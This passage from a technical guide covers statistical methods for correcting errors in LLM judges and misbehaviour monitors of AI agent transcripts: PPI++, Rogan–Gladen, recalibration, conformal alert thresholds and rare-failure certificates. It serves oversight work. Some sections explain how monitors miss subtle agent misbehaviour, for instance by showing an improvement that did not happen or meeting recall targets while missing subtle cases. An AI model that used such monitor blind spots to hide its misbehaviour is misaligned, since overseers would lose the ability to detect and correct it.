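In the example λ* is 0.43 and the standard error is 0.013, the only one of the three corrections that improves on the reviewers.

About 47% of flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour, compared with 2% of unflagged ones, so a flag raises the probability of misbehaviour by 45 percentage points. The value λ* = 0.43 is this difference multiplied by n/(n + m), which is close to 1 when most transcripts are unlabeled. An extra flag therefore raises the estimated number of cases by a little under half with PPI++, compared with one under PPI and almost one and a half under Rogan–Gladen.

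Two unlucky samples show the effect of these weights. In the first, the reviewers happen to draw 50 cases of misbehaviour instead of 40, and the monitor has its usual error rates. In the second, they draw the usual 40 cases, but the monitor raises only 27 false alarms among the rest instead of 36. In both examples, the monitor flags 17% of the unlabeled transcripts.

| Method | λ | Estimate with too many cases | Estimate with too few false alarms | Standard error |
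|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.43 | 11.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 points |
| PPI | 1 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 10.0% | 13.1% | 2.3 points |

The estimate from human labels alone is exposed to the first kind of bad luck, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate to the second. PPI++ mixes the two estimates in the proportion that gives the smallest overall variance.

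*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with the optimal λ reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which fits the base rate and both error rates to all the data at once, reaches the same limit. PPI has a higher variance than these two, and Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect.

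Their simulations used 2,000 items, between 20 and 200 human labels, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, and with only 20 labels the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased.

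The proof requires the labeled items to be a random sample of the items whose rate the developer wants to know. It also applies only to large samples, where the labels determine λ* almost exactly. With few labels, the error in estimating λ* reduces the gain.

### Why rare events gain so little

How much PPI++ improves on human labels depends on the correlation ρ between the scorer's verdicts and the true labels. At the optimal weight,

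Var = π(1 − π)/m × (1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)), with ρ² = J² × π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example ρ² is 0.31, so the 400 labels are worth about 570 labels without a monitor. The same monitor is worth much less when misbehaviour is rare, as the standard errors for 400 random labels show:

| Base rate | Humans alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels needed to match PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
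| 1% | 0.50 points | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.49 | 420 |
| 10% | 1.50 points | 2.29 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 570 |
| 30% | 2.29 points | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 740 |
| 50% | 2.50 points | 2.63 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 760 |

The monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, only 7.5% of its flags are correct. If one batch of transcripts has more flags than another, the difference is almost certainly due to false alarms, so the flags are a poor measure of how much misbehaviour the batch contains. PPI++ therefore gives them almost no weight, and running the monitor on 9,600 extra transcripts saves the developer only 20 labels. PPI and Rogan–Gladen set the weight by fixed rules and do much worse than the reviewers' labels alone. With a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 1% can't distinguish a rare problem from one that affects 5% of transcripts.

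A monitor therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate to help measure rare events. If its specificity were 0.999 and its sensitivity stayed at 0.80, ρ² at a base rate of 1% would be about 0.71, and the 400 labels would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,200 labels without the monitor.

### The most a judge can save

Adding unlabeled items reduces only the terms divided by n, so the benefit levels off. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that no unbiased method based on randomly chosen labels can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), however many items the judge scores. Its main theorem shows that this factor is at most two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

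If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Suppose another judge is also right 90% of the time, but catches every wrong answer and rejects an equal number of right ones. Half of its rejections are mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce that number by at most a factor of four.

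The same limit applies to monitors for rare events. The monitor in the running example is right on 89% of transcripts, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 90%. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor would have to be right on more than 99% of transcripts to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which experts picked the better of two answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict helped a little, and raised the factor slightly above two for a model five percentage points less accurate than the judge. Both judges and the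 models they judge have since become stronger, but the theorem depends only on which of the two is better at the task.

There are ways around the limit. When an answer is much easier to check than to produce, a judge can be more reliable than the model it evaluates, even if the judge could not have done the task itself. A frontier model may also judge older or cheaper models well, and these are still worth evaluating.

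The theorem assumes that the labels are a simple random sample, so another way around it is to choose which items to label. With the same monitor, the stratified design from the previous section saves a factor of 2, compared with 1.43 for PPI++ on randomly sampled labels. Stratification uses the monitor's flags before labeling to focus review where labels are most informative, whereas PPI++ uses them afterward to correct for an unlucky sample.

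Fisch and colleagues' *Stratified PPI* applies the correction within each stratum before combining the results, so λ can be higher where the judge is better. But when Dorner and colleagues compared it with ordinary stratified sampling for frontier models, the judge's verdicts also rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets a judge's error rates vary between strata and includes them in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. Bayesian versions of these corrections start with a range of plausible error rates, such as one from an earlier calibration, and narrow it as labels arrive. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and makes it more stable when positives are few, but the result then depends partly on the assumption that the old error rates still hold.

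### Tests on simulated and real judgments

A correction should produce a better estimate and an interval with the right *coverage*, which is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge (specificity 0.7, sensitivity 0.9) at 21 levels of true accuracy from 0 to 100%. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and they repeated it 10,000 times. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at the few levels of accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The Rogan–Gladen intervals had close to 95% coverage at every level.

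The researchers also give a rule for dividing the calibration items between right and wrong answers. It sets the ratio of wrong to right answers at (1/p − 1) × √κ, where p is the judge's raw rate and κ is its error rate on wrong answers divided by its error rate on right ones. For the simulated judge, κ is 3, so at a raw rate of 60% the rule assigns 107 of the 200 labels to wrong answers and 93 to right ones. The rule produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

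The rule's derivation assumes that the judge's error rates are close to zero, so that the raw rate is close to the true one. In the running example, the rule gives a split of about 90 transcripts with misbehaviour and 310 without, while the variance formula gives an optimal split of about 52 and 348. The standard error hardly differs between the two (2.34 and 2.28 points). Nobody knows which transcripts contain misbehaviour until a reviewer has read them, so a developer can choose the split only when the calibration set comes from an archive of labeled items or contains planted cases.

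Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They treated the votes as true labels, used 10% of them for calibration and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the remaining comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. The 95% intervals covered the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

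They then asked whether the judge had been worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a lower variance than the human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85, which means a J above 0.71. Even when both are 0.90, the variance is lower only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to lower the variance at any true rate, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The same judge can be accurate enough on one task but not on another because its error rates depend on how hard the answers are to tell apart.

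This comparison is stronger evidence against Rogan–Gladen than against the judges. Because PPI++ can set λ close to zero, its variance is never higher than that of the human labels alone, except for the error added by estimating λ, which may be noticeable in small samples. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, again with 10% of the votes as calibration labels. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they ruled out little. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and its equivalents. By the usual normal approximation, however, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46 on these votes, and they seem to have added no precision.

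### Ratings with more than two values

Many judges give grades rather than verdicts. Rogan–Gladen extends to this case if the developer estimates how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade, then inverts the resulting table. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of conference papers that avoided extreme grades. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept" and 50 a "strong reject", but the judge gave these grades to about 312 and 40. After correction with 200 labeled papers, the estimates were 265 and 54. A table for six grades has 30 free entries, so rare grades need many labels, and a developer may have to merge some of those grades.

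PPI and PPI++ work for grades without such a table, but PPI++ is no longer always the best choice. It assumes that each extra point from the judge reflects the same increase in true quality. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ intervals remained valid when this assumption was false, but estimating the average true quality separately for each grade gave narrower intervals. A monitor that scores severity from 1 to 10 may well need these separate estimates if the step from 8 to 9 reflects a larger increase in true severity than the step from 2 to 3.

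### When the base rate changes

Developers want to save labels by applying last month's calibration to this month's transcripts, but the methods can then give very different estimates. Suppose reviewers labeled 400 transcripts in a month with 10% misbehaviour, and misbehaviour then rises to 20% while the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The monitor now flags 24%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%, which is correct. PPI subtracts last month's average error of 7 points and gives 17%. PPI++ gives 10% + 0.43 × (24% − 17%) = 13%.

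A rise of ten points in the base rate raises the flagged share by J × 10, or seven points, and the estimate moves by λ times that. PPI therefore picks up 70% of the change and PPI++ only 30%. Fiedler shows that an estimate of this form is correct at every base rate only if λ equals 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is more precise because it assumes that labeled and unlabeled items have the same base rate. It therefore treats a difference in their flagged shares as mostly chance, which is wrong when the base rate has really changed.

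Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They fixed the accuracy of the model under test at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. They argue that such mismatches are common, because developers build calibration sets to study a judge's errors and then keep them for a long time, while new test data arrive with different true rates.

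Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, so the two groups are answering different questions. PPI++ is better for a fresh random sample, and Rogan–Gladen is better for an old calibration as long as the scorer's error rates have not changed. But a change in the base rate often comes with a change in the error rates. Suppose that two thirds of the misbehaviour in the example is blatant, with a sensitivity of 0.95, and one third subtle, with a sensitivity of 0.50. Together that makes 0.80. If the developer trains the agents to stop the blatant kind, and subtle cases come to make up two thirds of the total, the overall sensitivity falls to 0.65 even though the monitor treats each kind exactly as before. The last column of this table shows what happens if the base rate stays at 10%:

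| Method, with last month's labels | True rate 20% | True rate 2% | True rate 10%, subtler cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PPI++ | 13.0% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| PPI | 17.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20.0% | 2.0% | 7.9% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is correct in the first two columns but furthest from the true value in the third, where it shows an improvement that did not happen. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much the estimate varies. With a true rate of 2%, its standard error would still be about 2.3 percentage points, so the developer could not rule out a rate of 6%.

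Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length, style or type of prompt can change a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for each group, such as short and long answers, and correcting within each. That works for features the developer can see in every transcript, but not for the subtlety of misbehaviour, which the developer can't always see.

### One calibration for two models

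Developers reuse calibrations across months, and also across models, by estimating a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to all the other models. Fiedler tested this with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with an answer key, so the true accuracies are known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in mathematics and biology. In the table, each gap is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points.

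| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

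In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points. Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind using one judge and 22 points behind using the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. When two models share a calibration, the false-alarm rate cancels out of their difference, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. The numbers in the table fit a calibration on Qwen's answers, for example −11.5 / 0.53 ≈ −22. Because J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges the gap but can't change its sign, so a shared calibration can't correct a comparison in which the judge favored the wrong model.

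Separate calibrations avoided the confident error but needed twice as many labels. With separate calibrations, Rogan–Gladen estimated the biology gap for Mistral Large at −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the sign right for both judges but estimated the gap at about three times its true size, and most of its intervals lay entirely above the true value. A judge with a J of 0.09 on one model's answers is barely better than guessing, so its verdicts contain little information for any correction to use.

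Fiedler proposes that developers check both J and ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two models, before they trust a comparison. In biology ΔJ was −0.29 and −0.35, and both intervals excluded zero, so the check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics both intervals included zero, but shared calibration still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats a small ΔJ as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a comparison.

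ΔJ can miss the problem because differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in J. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's answers, and 0.8 and 0.8 on another's. J is 0.6 for both, so ΔJ is zero, but the judge favours the first model by accepting a larger share of both its right and wrong answers. If both models are right half the time, their raw rates are 60% and 50%, and a shared calibration widens this gap from 10 points to 17. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

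A judge can agree with people often and still misstate a model's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's agreement rate is r, the error can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so without further assumptions the judge can only rank models whose accuracies differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). GPT-4 reached 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, and at that rate the models must differ by more than 30 percentage points. The paper also proves that on questions with two possible answers, better models get lower raw scores if every model under test gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the judge's answer, so the judge marks it wrong.

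### Choosing an estimator

If the labeled items are a random sample of the items being measured, PPI++ is the best default, and a developer should also report the estimate from human labels alone. The two estimates rarely differ by much. When they do, the usual cause is an unlucky sample or one that was not random. If the labels come from stratified sampling, the estimate has to use each item's selection probability.

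The squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and labels in the calibration set indicates whether a scorer is worth including. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb, based on simulations with small samples, that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The limit on savings is a factor of about 1.7 at the higher threshold and 1.25 at the lower one. The monitor in the running example has a ρ² of 0.31 at a base rate of 10%, which is between the thresholds, and 0.05 at a base rate of 1%, which is far below the lower one.

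Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies such corrections automatically and does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. The package makes PPI++ more stable with small calibration sets by pulling the estimated λ towards a target computed from the labeled data and widening the resulting interval to reflect the uncertainty in λ. The minimum of 15 suits evaluations in which both outcomes are common. But if only 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a random sample of 15 will contain none about one time in five, and sensitivity then cannot be estimated.

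The package also provides corrected versions of nine common significance tests, because Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, plausibly because a very consistent judge makes so little random error that even a slight preference for one system's style looks significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge that had passed validation with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant difference where none existed.

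Rogan–Gladen is the right choice when the labels come from a population with a different base rate and the developer has evidence that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. It needs a high J and many positive and negative labels. For a comparison of two models, labels for each model's own answers are safer than a shared calibration, and both models should answer the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If J is low on either model, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a clearer result.

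### When to relabel

A developer who switches to a new judge can reuse the existing human labels by running the judge on the same items. The developer needs new labels when the monitored model is updated or its tasks or instructions change, because any of these can change how often the judge errs.

Between such events, the flagged share gives some warning. With 10,000 transcripts a month, chance moves it by less than half a percentage point in a typical month. If it rises from 17% to 24%, either misbehaviour has doubled from 10% to 20% or the false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to about 18%. Reviewers can distinguish the two by checking a small sample of flagged transcripts. Out of 50, they would confirm about 33 if misbehaviour had doubled and about 17 if the false-alarm rate had risen.

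A fall in the flagged share is harder to interpret. If it drops from 17% to 13%, misbehaviour may have fallen to about 4%, or the monitor's sensitivity may have fallen from 0.80 to 0.40. About 26% of flags are correct in the first case and 31% in the second, too small a difference to detect with 50 labels. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart by labelling a random 200 of the unflagged transcripts, where they would find about two cases of misbehaviour if the agents had improved and about 14 if the monitor had got worse.

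The share of transcripts a monitor flags can stay the same even when the rate of misbehaviour and the monitor's accuracy have changed. The monitor would still flag 17% if misbehaviour rose to 17.5% while its sensitivity fell to 0.50. Developers therefore need to label a small random sample at regular intervals, including unflagged transcripts, even when the flagged share is steady.

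## Turning scores into probabilities and alert thresholds

Correcting a rate takes only yes-or-no verdicts, but choosing transcripts for review takes scores. Suppose the monitor in the running example scores every transcript from 0 to 1 and flags those that score 0.5 or more. Its scores fall into four bands:

| Average score | Transcripts | With misbehaviour | Share with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
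| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 400 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 7,300 | 50 | 0.7% |

The 1,700 flagged transcripts are those in the top two bands. If the scores were calibrated, 80% of the transcripts in the 0.80 band would contain misbehaviour, but only a third do.

A *reliability diagram* shows such errors at a glance. The developer sorts labeled transcripts into bands by score and plots the share with misbehaviour in each band against the band's average score. The points of a calibrated scorer lie on the diagonal. All four of this monitor's points lie below it, so its scores are too high everywhere. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each band weighted by its size:

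ECE = 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.467 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.093 = 0.16.

ECE depends on where the developer draws the bands, and opposite errors within a band cancel out. It also overstates miscalibration when labels are few, because chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. With these four bands, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on 400 random labels and about 0.05 on 50.

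The monitor still ranks transcripts well, since each band contains a larger share of misbehaviour than the one below it. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) lists common reasons why an informative score has the wrong scale, such as training on a different population or drift in the data over time. The ranking is enough for a reviewer who has time to read the 500 most suspicious transcripts, but deciding whether to block an action requires a probability, so that the harm of the action can be weighed against the downside of blocking it.

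### Three ways to recalibrate a score

The usual remedy is to fit a map from scores to probabilities on the labeled items, without changing the scorer. Two of the standard maps use the *log-odds* of a score s, log(s / (1 − s)), which is zero at s = 0.5 and goes to −∞ as s approaches 0 and to +∞ as s approaches 1.

*Platt scaling* fits a straight line, here in the form that Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses:

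log-odds of the probability = a × log-odds of the score + b.

The developer finds the a and b that make the observed labels most likely, which is ordinary logistic regression with one input. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T, fitted in the same way. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects scores that are too extreme in both directions, but temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5.

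*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the labeled items from lowest to highest score and writes 1 for each positive and 0 for each negative. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the two merge into a block that takes the average of its labels, and merging continues until the values never fall. The labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become the step function 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A weakness of the method is that it can produce extreme probabilities from very few labels. Here, two positives at the end of the list were enough to produce a probability of 100%.

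With correct labels for all 10,000 transcripts, and treating each band as a single score, the three maps give these probabilities:

| Average score | True share | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 78% | 97% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 38% | 84% | 33% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 8% | 38% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 7% | 0.7% |

Temperature scaling makes the 0.80 band slightly worse. Most transcripts are in the bottom band, where scores need to come down, and a single T can lower them only by pushing all scores away from 0.5. Platt scaling corrects most of the error, but a straight line cannot fit all four bands, and its estimate for the 0.40 band is half the true share. This error matters because that band contains 150 of the monitor's 200 misses.

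Isotonic regression fits best here only because there are many labels. A random sample of 50 transcripts contains about five cases of misbehaviour, so the 95% interval for Platt's slope runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.9 when the true value is 1.1. With so few labels, it is safer to fit only one parameter, either the intercept b with the slope fixed at 1, or the temperature T if the scorer is overconfident in both directions. With 500 labels, the slope is known to within about 0.24 and Platt scaling is a good choice. Isotonic regression would still have only about 25 transcripts in the top score band, so its estimate of the share that misbehave would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. With 5,000 labels, that margin shrinks to 5 points, and isotonic regression's step function can follow a curve that Platt scaling's straight line misses.

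These recommendations assume a base rate of 10%. They depend on the number of labels in the rarer class, so at a base rate of 1%, the recommendations for 500 labels roughly apply to a developer with 5,000. Checking any map requires labels that were not used to fit it. Recalibrating the score can also make the previous section's rate estimates more precise, and van der Laan and van der Laan prove that for large samples a linear recalibration amounts to PPI++.

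### Opposite errors in subgroups

A map fitted to all transcripts together can be accurate overall even if it is wrong for every kind of transcript. Suppose the developer has recalibrated the 0.80 band to 33%. The band contains 600 transcripts from coding tasks, 300 of which show misbehaviour, and 600 from web research, 100 of which do. The true probabilities are therefore 50% for coding and 17% for web research. The reliability diagram looks perfect, but reviewers who rely on the 33% figure will spend too little time on coding transcripts and too much on web research.

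*Multicalibration* requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. The basic algorithm takes each combination of group and score band, compares the average score with the share of positives, and shifts the scores if the gap exceeds a tolerance. Shifting one group's scores can worsen calibration in another, so the algorithm repeats these checks until every gap is within the tolerance.

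*A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that pick the better of two answers. It treats each known bias as miscalibration in a group of comparisons. For example, a judge that favours long answers is overconfident in the first answer when that answer is much longer. Because nobody can list every such group in advance, the paper's method, CallM, uses an algorithm to search for groups with systematic errors. It converts both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), compresses the difference between them, and gives the algorithm the result along with the judge's stated confidence.

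The paper proves a bound on the bias that remains in a group. Part of the bound is how much of the judge's error the embeddings fail to capture, multiplied by how much of the group membership they fail to capture. This product is small if either factor is small, so the method can correct a bias towards long answers even if the embeddings do not reveal length exactly. Telling the algorithm which group each item belongs to makes the second factor zero.

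The experiments used Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, on five datasets of human or benchmark preferences with between 709 and 73,900 comparisons. CallM reduced the largest calibration error among the groups for position, length and model family by a median of 64%, 60% and 46% respectively. Methods designed for particular biases, such as asking the judge twice with the answers swapped, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those methods use few or no labels, but CallM also did better than maps fitted to all the labels without regard to groups, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Naming the groups cut the remaining length error by about a third. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, because some corrected scores crossed 0.5 and changed the verdict.

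Fitting used four fifths of each dataset, or about 570 to 59,000 labels, and the largest gains came on the largest datasets. On the smallest, CallM only matched the accuracy of the best competing method, and its position error was still 13%, compared with 3% on the largest. The paper also reports "no strong evidence" of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations, but it counts evidence as strong only if the p-value is below about 0.00001, which rarely happens with a small dataset. With a few hundred labels, a developer would do better to choose two or three groups that matter and fit a separate shift b for each.

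### Whether to drop weak judges

Li argues that keeping only the most accurate of several judges, as developers often do, can be a mistake when the aim is a probability and some labels are available. If judges err independently, and each has its own probability q of being right that is the same whichever answer is better, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each judge by log(q / (1 − q)). A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its votes and makes it as useful as the first. Only a judge that is right 50% of the time contributes nothing, because its weight is zero.

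Li also proves that adding a judge can never worsen the best achievable probability estimate, because the combination can always exclude that judge. The proof assumes that the judges' reliabilities are known, but a developer with few labels has to estimate them, and each additional judge adds another estimate that could be wrong.

Li tested whether the advantage remains after estimation by comparing full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the best three, five or ten judges on four benchmarks. Before calibration, the smaller panels often did better. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, the best five judges were right 79% of the time and the full panel 74%. After calibration, the full panel had the lower log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) in 11 of 12 comparisons. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's log loss was 0.006,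 compared with 0.013 for a smaller panel.

Those losses are suspiciously low. In one JudgeBench test, recalibrating the combined score raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, although it barely changed the order of the items. Rescaling a single score can do that only if test labels leaked into the fitting, or if nearly all the correct answers are on the same side and the recalibration learns to predict that side every time. Li's finding that about 30 labels are enough comes from the same experiments. The theoretical argument is sound, and a developer should not discard a judge for low accuracy alone, but the experiments do not establish how much a weak judge adds or how many labels are needed to measure this.

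### An alert threshold with a guarantee

Calibrated probabilities let a developer choose a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error would be, but they come with no guarantee. *Split conformal prediction* provides one for any distribution of scores. Li uses it to give each comparison a set of verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Applying it only to positive items gives an alert threshold with a target *recall* (sensitivity).

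Suppose a developer wants a monitor to catch 95% of misbehaviour. The developer collects n labeled cases of misbehaviour that were not used to train or calibrate the monitor, and sorts them by score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down, and the monitor flags everything at or above it. If a new case of misbehaviour comes from the same source as the labeled ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of falling below the threshold is therefore at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than 5%.

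This is also why the method needs at least 19 positives. With 19, k is 1, and a new positive scores below all of them one time in 20. With 18, the chance is one in 19, or 5.3%, which is too high, so the only threshold that meets the target is one that flags every transcript.

Finding 19 positives in a random sample takes about 190 labels on average at a base rate of 10%, and about 19,000 at a base rate of 0.1%. To be 95% sure of finding 19, the developer should plan for about 265 labels at the 10% rate and 27,000 at the 0.1% rate. Labeling only flagged transcripts is not a valid way to reduce these numbers, because it leaves out every case that the monitor missed.

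In the running example, 400 random labels yield about 40 positives, and the threshold is the second-lowest score among those positives. If the monitor also flags the 0.40 band, its true recall reaches 95% (950 of the 1,000 cases). Flagged transcripts then increase from 1,700 to 2,700, and false alarms nearly double from 900 to 1,750.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the threshold from any one set may have lower recall. With 19 positives, about one set in seven gives a threshold with a true recall below 90%. To be 95% confident that their particular threshold reaches 95% recall, a developer needs 59 positives, because the chance that 59 positives all score above the lowest-scoring 5% of positives is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 59 positives requires labeling about 59,000 randomly sampled cases.

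The guarantee also covers only cases that the reviewers call positive. If they overlook subtle cases of misbehaviour, the threshold is set without them, and the monitor could miss all such cases while still meeting its target.

### Certifying that failures are rare

Sometimes a developer only needs assurance that a model's failure rate is below a limit L, not an estimate of the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical test for this from a few human labels and many verdicts from an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above L, and certifies the model only if the data would be surprising under that assumption.

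First, the developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human labels. The straight line from the first section then converts L into the share of outputs that the judge would mark as failures at exactly that rate, (1 − Sp) + J × L. Finally, the developer subtracts a margin for sampling error and certifies the model if the judge's actual share is lower still. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model at the limit, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

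L'(1 − L') / n + L² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁ + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀,

where L' is the converted limit, n is the number of judged outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled failures and non-failures.

If the monitor is the judge and the limit is 15%, the converted limit is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 20.5%. With the usual 400 labels the margin is 2.8 points, so the monitor must flag less than 17.7% for the test to certify the agents. It flags 17% on average, so the test would certify these agents about 66% of the time. Using the monitor's verdicts makes the test weaker, since an ordinary test on the 400 human labels alone would certify them about 92% of the time.

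Feng and colleagues give the exact condition for the judge to help. With true failure rate π and large samples, it is

J² > [ L² × Se(1 − Se)/π + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − π) ] / (π(1 − π)).

For the monitor, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 1.20. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would pass easily, with 0.88 on the left and 0.21 on the right. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, their test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but tests based on PPI were usually better still. The main advantage of their test is that it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each of the judge's error rates.

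The paper's theorem limits false certificates only up to error terms that vanish as the samples grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample control claimed in the abstract. The authors acknowledge that their normal approximation may not hold when failures are rare, which is when a safety certificate is most useful. An exact calculation is safer in that case. If people check 3,000 random outputs and find no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Both kinds of certificate assume that the human labels are correct.

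### Which labels to accept and which to send to experts

A developer may instead want a label for every item, for instance to build a training set, without paying experts to label them all. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, accept machine labels whose confidence is above a cutoff and send the rest to experts. They choose the cutoff so that, with 95% probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is no higher than a chosen limit.

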